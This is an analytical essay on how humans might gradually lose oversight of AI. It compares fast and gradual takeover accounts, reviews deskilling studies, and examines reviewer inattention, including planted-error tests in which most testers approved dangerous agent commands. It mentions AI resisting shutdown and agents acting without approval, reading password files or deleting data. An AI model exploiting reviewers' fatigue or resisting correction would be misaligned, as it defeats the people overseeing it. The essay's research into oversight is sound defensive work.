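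Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. One large sell order set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, and nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared and largely came back within half an hour. The crash took minutes, but the shift to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. This is good evidence that a slow build-up can produce a sudden failure, but poor evidence that such a failure can be irreversible, because prices recovered almost at once and regulators worked out what had happened.

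Most of the separate harms in Kasirzadeh's account already exist in some form, and researchers have documented cascading failures in power grids and financial markets. That AI's harms would combine strongly enough to cause an unrecoverable collapse is still a conjecture. It is hard to test because Kasirzadeh doesn't specify the critical threshold and allows for temporary recoveries along the way, so a single good or bad year would be weak evidence.

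### Comparing fast and gradual accounts

Chin describes sudden loss of control as caused by a single capable AI system whose actions lead fairly directly to catastrophe. Gradual loss arises from feedback and interaction among many systems and organisations, none of which intends the result. The table compares the two kinds of account on the points that matter most for oversight.

| | Fast accounts | Gradual accounts |
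|---|---|---|
| AI ability required | Far beyond people in most fields | Good and cheap enough to replace people in most roles, or less if small harms accumulate |
| Hostile AI goals | Goals that conflict with people's, though not malice | Not required |
| Warning time | Days to months | Usually years or decades |
| Visibility | Little to see until very late | Many visible changes, but the main measures may look good |
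| Part of oversight capacity that fails first | Time | Skill and information, the power to act, or spare time, depending on the account |
| Can people undo the loss? | Probably not, once the system can resist | Yes at first, at a rising cost, and later perhaps not |

In the gradual account that Kulveit and colleagues give, people could lose control even if every AI system did just what its owner asked. In accounts where control is lost fast, by contrast, an AI's goal can put it in conflict with people, even if it doesn't hate them. Kasirzadeh recounts Bostrom's example of a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which gets rid of people because they might switch it off.

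In the gradual accounts, people get more warning, but the signs are harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues think people could keep getting richer through much of the process while economic growth hides their shrinking influence over the economy. A finance minister who looked at GDP, crime and tax revenue might see only improvement.

Whether people could reverse the loss is the least certain entry in the table. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano describes a world where the collective system of AI workers has become much more powerful than people. He says people eventually couldn't roll back the changes, because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the system could stop them. The first reason is dependence, which can arise even if every AI system would obey an order to shut down. The second is active loss of control, as in the fast accounts.

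In his replies to the critic, Christiano allows that a slow decline may end abruptly, unless people are too disorganised even to put up a fight. People who had already lost the ability to evaluate AI would then be poorly placed to notice that a system had begun to act against them.

### Would AI that served each user faithfully prevent this?

One argument that people couldn't gradually lose control is that their own AI systems would protect them. If every person and organisation had an AI system that faithfully served their interests, it would warn them about misleading statistics, argue their case to officials, and object to any arrangement that left them powerless.

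Christiano's argument describes what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. His own median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the comments on his essay, the researcher Carl Shulman raises a strong objection, arguing that an outcome halfway between keeping and losing control would be unstable. He argues that people with fairly faithful AI would immediately use it to build more faithful AI, and would largely reverse problems such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

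The objection is weaker against the argument about institutions. Kulveit and colleagues hold that a society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what it is instructed to do, because advice that is good for each user can be bad for all of them together.

Suppose ten competing companies each spend £2 million a year on human review of their AI. Each company that stops reviewing raises the risk of an industry-wide failure, at an expected cost of £300,000 to each of the ten. A company that stops saves £2 million and bears only £300,000 of the added expected cost, so it gains £1.7 million whatever the others do. If all ten stop, each saves £2 million but bears £3 million in expected costs, leaving it £1 million worse off than if they had all kept reviewing. Faithful AI advisers that each considered only their own company's choice would calculate this gain correctly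 and recommend stopping.

Faithful advisers could also notice the trap and negotiate an agreement to keep reviewing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for bargaining and cooperation. This is the most hopeful version of the objection, and the arguments for gradual loss of control don't rule it out. But someone would have to enforce the agreement and check that each company complies, which is itself a form of oversight. The agreement would also address only harm to the ten companies. If a failure mostly hurt their customers, the companies might all prefer to stop reviewing, and their faithful AI would help them do so.

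Faithful AI also doesn't make its users equally powerful. A worker's AI can present the best possible case for a pay rise, but if the employer no longer needs the worker, the employer's equally faithful AI will advise against it. Users would need a way to know whether their AI was faithful, too. Someone who could no longer judge its advice might not notice if a new version slightly favoured the interests of the company that made it over their own.

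Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects humans to lose control even if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a very wide range of human tasks) acts in humanity's best interests. People would hand over more and more decisions because the AI decides better, and would lose skills such as critical thinking as a result. Institutions would then begin to resist human decisions as slower and worse. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone judged unable to make them. Each person would have to choose between making their own decisions with worse results and submitting to a benevolent guardian.

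Krook's argument rests partly on the value judgement that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. A reader who rejects this may see little wrong with the outcome. The argument also rests on the empirical claim that people will hand over decisions to AI and lose skills as a result. Krook assumes that AI will become much smarter than people, and cites a model of Bostrom's in which its intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months, so his version does not avoid an intelligence explosion. A more modest version requires only AI that usually makes better decisions than its users in some area, such as choosing a pension.

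Handing over such a choice doesn't end oversight if the user can still take it back, or if other people can still judge whether the AI chose well. In an ordinary conservatorship, a court can review what the guardian does and end the arrangement. People would need to keep enough skill to do the same with Krook's guardian.

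## Do people lose the skills to check AI when it does their work?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the operator's ordinary work used to be, because failures are unusual and often urgent. The operator also gets much less practice. If a new control system handled 99 per cent of the 200 faults an operator used to fix by hand each year, the operator would handle only two, probably the hardest ones.

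Bainbridge thought automation would damage operators' physical skill and knowledge. Operators who stop controlling a process by hand lose their sense of timing, so they overshoot and then overcorrect. They also find it harder to recall how the process behaves, which they can only learn by acting and seeing what happens. The operators of her day had mostly learned the work by hand before the automation arrived, but she warned that later generations would lack those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely step in.

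Her two worries match the two forms of deskilling, losing a skill and never acquiring it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* takes its title from the second. Some retraining is often enough for an expert who has lost a skill, but not for someone who never learned it.

### Experts who stop practising

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument because autopilots have done most of their flying for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working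 out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

Pilots' skill at flying by hand fades to some extent. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The study didn't follow pilots over time, so some of the differences between pilots may have existed before they had much automation to rely on.

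The best-known evidence on whether people lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that every doctor in the study had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies and had the software on only some days.

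The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the procedures.

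The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the adjustment missed. Detection may also vary with the season. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the centres also became much busier. They did 795 procedures in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, including 734 with AI, so doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were tired, whether or not they had AI.

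The doctors also kept doing colonoscopies without AI, averaging about 42 each in the first period and 34 in the second. It would be strange for someone who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to forget how to spot an adenoma while still practising this much. A change in attention seems more likely to me than a loss of knowledge, and the researchers suggested that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* treats changes in focus and in where doctors look as open possibilities.

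*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among doctors in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' results before and after were almost the same.

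The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software did not decline, though the doctors may have been improving with experience anyway.

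The two trials also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may disappear once they stop using the software. That would be reassuring about their underlying skill, but less so about oversight, because people who oversee AI normally have to catch its errors while still using it every day.

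### Beginners who learn with AI

Computer programming offers more direct evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

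Those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for the others, according to Lenharo's report. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI users were not significantly faster either. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on what people asked the AI to do. Participants who had it write or debug their code fell into three groups with average scores of 24 to 39 per cent. Groups that asked it for explanations, or asked it only conceptual questions, averaged 65 to 86 per cent. These groups had two to seven members each. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may simply have asked better questions.

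Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Experienced people can also fail to learn a new tool or method that their job requires. The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library, Trio, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using it at work.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in Turkish high schools, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 pupils practised mathematics in one of three ways: with ordinary classroom materials, with an unrestricted chatbot, or with an AI tutor that gave hints designed by teachers. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, summarises the results:

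| | Practice scores, compared with ordinary practice | Later exam scores without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| Guided tutor | 127 per cent higher | No significant difference |

The guided tutor avoided the harm, but pupils learned no more with it than from ordinary practice, even though their practice scores rose enormously while they were using it. A school that looked only at those scores would have thought both tools a great success.

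### Giving up sooner

AI might also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved a series of problems, some with the help of a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

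In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had just lost access to the chatbot solved 57 per cent of the final problems, while people who had never had it solved 74 per cent. Those who had lost access also skipped more problems. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and the chatbot could have helped weaker participants avoid exclusion.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71 against 77 per cent), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 percentage points. People who had lost the chatbot skipped 8 per cent of the problems, while the others skipped 1 per cent.

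In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about as many as people who never had AI. The groups had done equally well on the earlier test, but its three easy problems might not have revealed differences in ability.

People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, so these experiments are better evidence that people put in less effort just after losing help, and had missed some practice, than that they had lost the skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect could have worn off by the next day. If it lasts, it matters for oversight because checking is often tedious, and a reviewer who gives up early will miss faults that they have the skill to find.

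### People who learned from AI

Some people keep what they learn with AI. In the best-known example, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents. Agents with an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the newest and least skilled gained the most. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that when the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

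As Tsipursky points out, this was one kind of work at one company, and the evidence from outages is suggestive rather than conclusive. The findings are still quite hard to reconcile with the idea that AI help always weakens people's skills. An agent reads a suggestion, perhaps changes it, and sees at once how the customer reacts, while a pupil who copies an answer gets no such feedback.

Students can benefit as well. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. That group scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Cheating might account for about a third of the immediate gain. Students who had AI write for them produced better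 essays at first, but that advantage disappeared when they had to write alone.

The students spent the same time with or without AI, and those who had it spent more of that time reading. Contractor and Reyes warn that this may not happen outside a laboratory, because many people use AI to finish sooner. If a student learns 20 per cent more per hour with AI but studies for half as long, the student learns 40 per cent less overall.

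Two experiments with lawyers and law students add to the case for optimism. In a randomised trial by Autor and colleagues, 133 patent lawyers worked for three months with or without an AI tool. According to the newsletter The Signal, those who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't on a final test without AI. The gain came from senior lawyers. Junior lawyers who had used the tool did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly than in the group that never had it. The researchers suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can learn much from AI.

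Midwest Frontier AI describes the other experiment, in which about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota used AI either from the start of their work or only for the final edit. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used it from the start did better later, even after losing access. Because both groups used AI, this is weaker evidence about the effect of having AI at all.

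Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, much longer than any of these experiments lasted. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice records, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. In the general pool, programmers with stronger signs gained about 6 per cent less in skill ratings after ChatGPT's release. Among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, he found no significant link between these signs and skill ratings. Some of them did better after their practice began to show more of these signs. Yao's explanation is that contests without AI screen out people who let it do their practice for them.

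A general claim that AI destroys skill is hard to defend given these studies. People tend to learn when AI explains things or gives them something to react to, and learn less when it gives them a finished answer. But few of the experiments randomly assigned people to these ways of using AI. The school experiment did, and it only partly supports the pattern because its guided tutor prevented harm but had no lasting benefit.

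### Is checking the same skill as doing?

Most of these researchers tested whether people could do a task alone, but someone overseeing AI has to judge work that already exists.

Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 are correct. An air traffic controller can see that two aircraft are on course to collide without being able to fly either. If most AI work were like this, people could lose the skill of doing it and still oversee it well.

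Checking work is much more like doing it when the fault is an omission. Suppose AI drafts a supply contract that reads well but doesn't limit the buyer's liability. To notice this, a lawyer must already have some idea of what the contract should contain. Cline (2026) argues that legal review differs from drafting because the reviewer starts with material that someone or something else has organised. That makes the work easier, but it can also steer the reviewer away from questions the draft doesn't address. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers often struggle to evaluate AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues, and that junior lawyers struggle most.

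A Brookings essay attributes the ability to spot such faults to years of working through cases unaided and getting some wrong. This fits Shen and Tamkin's debugging result, but it leaves open whether people could learn to check by practising checking. A trainee who reviewed hundreds of contracts with planted faults, and was told after each one what they had missed, might become a good reviewer without drafting many contracts.

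The main studies differ in how closely their tests resemble the work of checking AI:

| Study | What people did without AI | How close is this to checking AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy in Poland and Norway | Looked for growths during real procedures | Close, because doctors need the same skill to find growths that the software misses |
| Shen and Tamkin | Found errors, read code and answered conceptual questions | Close, but in a quiz rather than a review of real AI work |
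| Casner and colleagues | Tracked their position and recognised failed instruments | Close, though the automation was not modern AI |
| Patent lawyers | Drafted patent text and critiqued sample drafts | Partly, because the reported average doesn't separate the two |
| School mathematics, and Liu and colleagues | Solved problems | Not very |
| Customer support | Handled chats | Not very |

The entry for patent lawyers draws on the trial's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025). Shen and Tamkin chose their questions with oversight in mind. They left out questions that required writing code because syntax errors could have distorted the scores and are easy to correct with AI or a web search.

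In both the pilot study and the programming experiment, the greatest weakness was in diagnosis, which is worrying because oversight depends on it. An organisation could easily miss this weakness if its managers assume that a pilot who can still land smoothly, or an engineer who can still write a short program, can recognise a malfunction equally well.

AI also leads people to take on work they never knew how to check. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI newly let them do. About 37 per cent described work they couldn't do before, and some said they had also learned new skills. These findings are self-reported. A developer who uses AI to build a database for the first time has lost no skill, but may be less able to judge the result than the specialist who would otherwise have built it.

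A direct test would give the same AI outputs, with planted errors, to people who had spent a year using AI and to similar people who had not. None of the studies in the table did this.

### Practice without AI

One remedy is for people to keep doing some of the work themselves. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that regular practice preserves manual flying skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

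Practice should include the skills people are most likely to lose. Pilots who only steer by hand while a computer navigates won't get better at navigating. Similarly, an engineer at the online shop would probably gain more from tracing an unexplained double charge without AI than from writing routine code by hand.

Regular practice without AI may not be enough to prevent deskilling. Doctors in the Polish study did almost half of their procedures without AI in the months when their detection rate fell. If the software caused the fall, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

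Other remedies change how people use AI. The school experiment supports tools that give hints instead of answers. Yao mentions evidence from medical diagnosis that favours having people try a case themselves before they consult the tool, and also recommends tests without AI at important points in training. A hospital or a software company could at least use these tests to find out which of its staff could still work alone.

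Regular practice without AI need not reduce output much. If AI doubles an engineer's output, ten days with it produce as much as twenty days without it. Working without AI on one of those ten days reduces the total to nineteen days' worth, a loss of 5 per cent. The loss from one day in ten stays below 10 per cent however much AI speeds up the work. It is not known whether one day in ten would be enough to preserve the skill of checking.

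### Effects over many years

Most of the experiments with modern AI lasted between an hour and a few months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why longer-term effects are hard to see. Records of how people use AI at work mostly concern skilled professionals and don't show whether anyone's ability has changed. Learning experiments measure ability, but mostly in students and beginners, and they don't follow the participants into years of ordinary work.

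Older automation gives a hint of what might happen. Lenharo describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues on accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The research covered only one group of accountants, but because they had used the system for so long, it is more relevant to gradual loss of oversight than a short study using fraction problems.

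The technology has also changed since most of these studies began. Shen and Tamkin tested an assistant that answered questions in a chat window, and they expect people to learn even less when they use agents that need little input. Today's agents can complete tasks that would take a person days, so users have far fewer chances to learn by accident. But these agents can also explain their work in more detail when asked.

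Failure to learn will be the slowest effect to appear. A programmer who started work when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 has only four years of experience, and senior colleagues who trained without it can still catch many of that programmer's mistakes. People who learned their trade with AI have not yet replaced those senior colleagues. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University, who studies how people and AI work together and expects deskilling to be "visible only in hindsight".

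## Do people check AI less carefully as they come to rely on it?

People can keep the skill to check AI and still fail to use it. An engineer who could easily recognise a bug that charges customers twice will miss it if they approve the change without reading it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that this is a normal result of how companies build and deploy AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their claim covers both inattention and lost skill. Inattention is easier to test because it can set in within an afternoon.

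### Why competent people miss errors

Automation bias might lead the engineer at the online shop to see two payment requests for one order in a test log and still approve a change, because the agent reports that everything works. Anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, affects what people look for. If the agent blames a failed payment on a slow bank server, the engineer will probably check the server first and may never suspect the shop's own code.

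Attention also fades when errors are rare. Suppose an AI system makes one error in every 200 outputs and each output takes two minutes to check. Reviewers then spend 6 hours 40 minutes checking for every error in the outputs. If they miss half the errors, they spend 13 hours 20 minutes, or most of two working days, for every error they catch. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.5 per cent of the time and might go weeks without hearing of a mistake. If the system became ten times as reliable, catching one error would take almost 17 working days.

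Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or open a file, and people who answer these requests all day stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person answering is usually also trying to finish a task, which each request delays.

Even careful users can't properly assess some of an AI agent's requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 problem reports and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent acted without the user approving each action. Some users choose a setting that allows everything because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving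 it authorises whatever the script contains.

### Less supervision in everyday use

Anthropic has published two studies of how much people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. For the first, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from February and August 2025. The longest run of actions without human input in each transcript averaged 9.8 in February and 21.2 in August. The average number of messages people sent the agent per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks became harder.

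The study describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose by using it. One employee worried much more about losing the skills to supervise Claude than about being able to work without it. Another compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed on their daily commute without question. Still, more than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

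The people who answered may not be typical even of Anthropic employees. About half responded to posts on internal channels. The rest were 64 of the 207 people the researchers messaged directly. The researchers then interviewed the first 53 to respond. Nobody answered anonymously, and everyone was assessing their employer's product, partly from memories of a year earlier. The transcripts avoid these problems, but they don't show how closely anyone read the agent's work. Someone who wrote to the agent less often may have reviewed the result more thoroughly afterwards.

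Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also covers customers. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, while new users did so in 5 per cent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

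That is a reasonable interpretation, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. Only 32 per cent of the interruptions in a large sample were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

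People may also be careful about one part of an agent's work and careless about another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance. This matters because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the code it hands over.

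Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Most of this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey can't show what caused the differences.

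Outside software, people sometimes hand over judgement about their own lives to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

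Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did next. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases appeared to increase between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. Users gave these moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that anyone has checked what the AI told them.

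Mitchell and colleagues worry that AI developers could make this worse by training systems on users' approval. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training would produce more of them, and people would check those even less. Each step is plausible, but the full loop is still a hypothesis.

### Justified trust and neglect

Checking less can be sensible. In the example with one error in 200 outputs, a reviewer who misses half the errors catches one in every 400 checks. If a two-minute check costs £2 of the reviewer's time, each error caught costs £800. That is too much to spend on finding a misspelt product name, but well worth paying to avoid charging thousands of customers twice. If a system made a tenth as many errors, each one caught would cost £8,000, so people should check fewer of its low-stakes outputs.

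Results can improve for a while even as reviewers check less carefully and catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewers catch half of them, so 25 get through. A new version makes only 10 errors, and the reviewers relax and catch just one, so nine get through. If a later update returns the error rate to its old level and the reviewers still catch only one in ten, 45 errors will get through, almost twice as many as at the start.

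A high approval rate for AI output could reflect either justified trust or neglect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, which would be appropriate if 97 per cent of requests were harmless. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything. But bad plans may be easier to recognise than bad commands, and people may reject a safe plan because they want something different.

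To tell justified trust from neglect, an organisation would need to estimate how many errors the AI makes by having independent experts recheck a random sample of approved outputs. It would also need to plant errors and measure what share its usual reviewers catch. If trust is justified, people check less only as the measured error rate falls, keep checking wherever a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and check more after an update makes the system worse. If people are neglecting their checks, they would catch a falling share of the planted errors in outputs they say they have reviewed.

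Data on everyday use hint at both justified trust and neglect. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That fits justified trust, though Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more freedom approved actions less carefully and didn't report using more safeguards to compensate. That looks more like neglect, but the survey doesn't show how many dangerous actions they let through.

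### How many planted errors do people catch?

Of these studies, Anthropic's report on auto mode includes the largest test with planted errors. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

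That fall is an absolute decline, though a break might reverse it. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. They worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, so they may have cared less than they would at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change. Even so, a catch rate this low is strong evidence that a permission request alone provides little protection.

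Experts did better under more favourable conditions. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos on ten criteria. The experts scored each video alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts rejected 44 per cent of the 26 valid planted errors, and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the AI's sound scores. They caught 55 per cent of the errors that were four points out, but only 29 per cent of those two points out.

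These experts had just formed their own opinion of each video, and the researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong. The researchers had also altered 34 of the 120 scores, so an expert who kept looking would soon find an error. People who see one error in 200 outputs would probably do worse. But judging a teaching video is fairly subjective, and some of the errors counted as missed may have been honest differences of opinion.

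Dong and colleagues stress that the experts often spotted a bad AI score without changing their own. This is less worrying than it sounds, because an expert who has already scored a video independently has no reason to change that score after deciding that the AI is wrong. It would be a failure if the AI's score took effect automatically and the expert did nothing to stop it.

Both experiments were short, and neither compared long-term AI users with other people, so they can't show how much long-term reliance contributed to the missed errors.

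### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support human overseers. Many add deliberate friction, meaning extra mental work at the moment of decision. For instance, a reviewer might have to record an opinion before seeing the AI's, or state what assumption an approval depends on. Other measures reserve human attention for the decisions that need it, or change who does the reviewing and for how long. The evidence for them varies a great deal:

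| Remedy | Evidence with people checking AI |
|---|---|
| Automated checks that handle routine requests | Anthropic tested one against human reviewers, and it caught far more dangerous commands |
| Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's | Experiments support friction of this general kind. Dong and colleagues used this order but had no comparison group |
| Reviewing related changes together, with each edit marked | In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected marked edits approved four types of risky action more carefully, which may reflect their general caution |
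| Planting known errors | Works as a measurement, but neither planted-error study tested whether it keeps people alert |
| Enforced breaks and rotation of reviewers | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with overseers of AI agents, though the fall within sessions gives a reason to try |
| Separating reviewers from those who benefit from approval, and rewarding careful review | Mitchell and colleagues argue for this on grounds of incentives and report no trial |

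In one experimental study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that friction that makes people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike such designs. A company that adds friction so risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Planting errors and timing reviews have a different drawback. Managers could use the results to monitor and punish staff, who would then learn to look careful.

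In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. An automated check now allows actions it judges safe and blocks risky ones, usually without asking the user. In the experiment with paid testers, this check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so also asking people to approve every action would have added very little.

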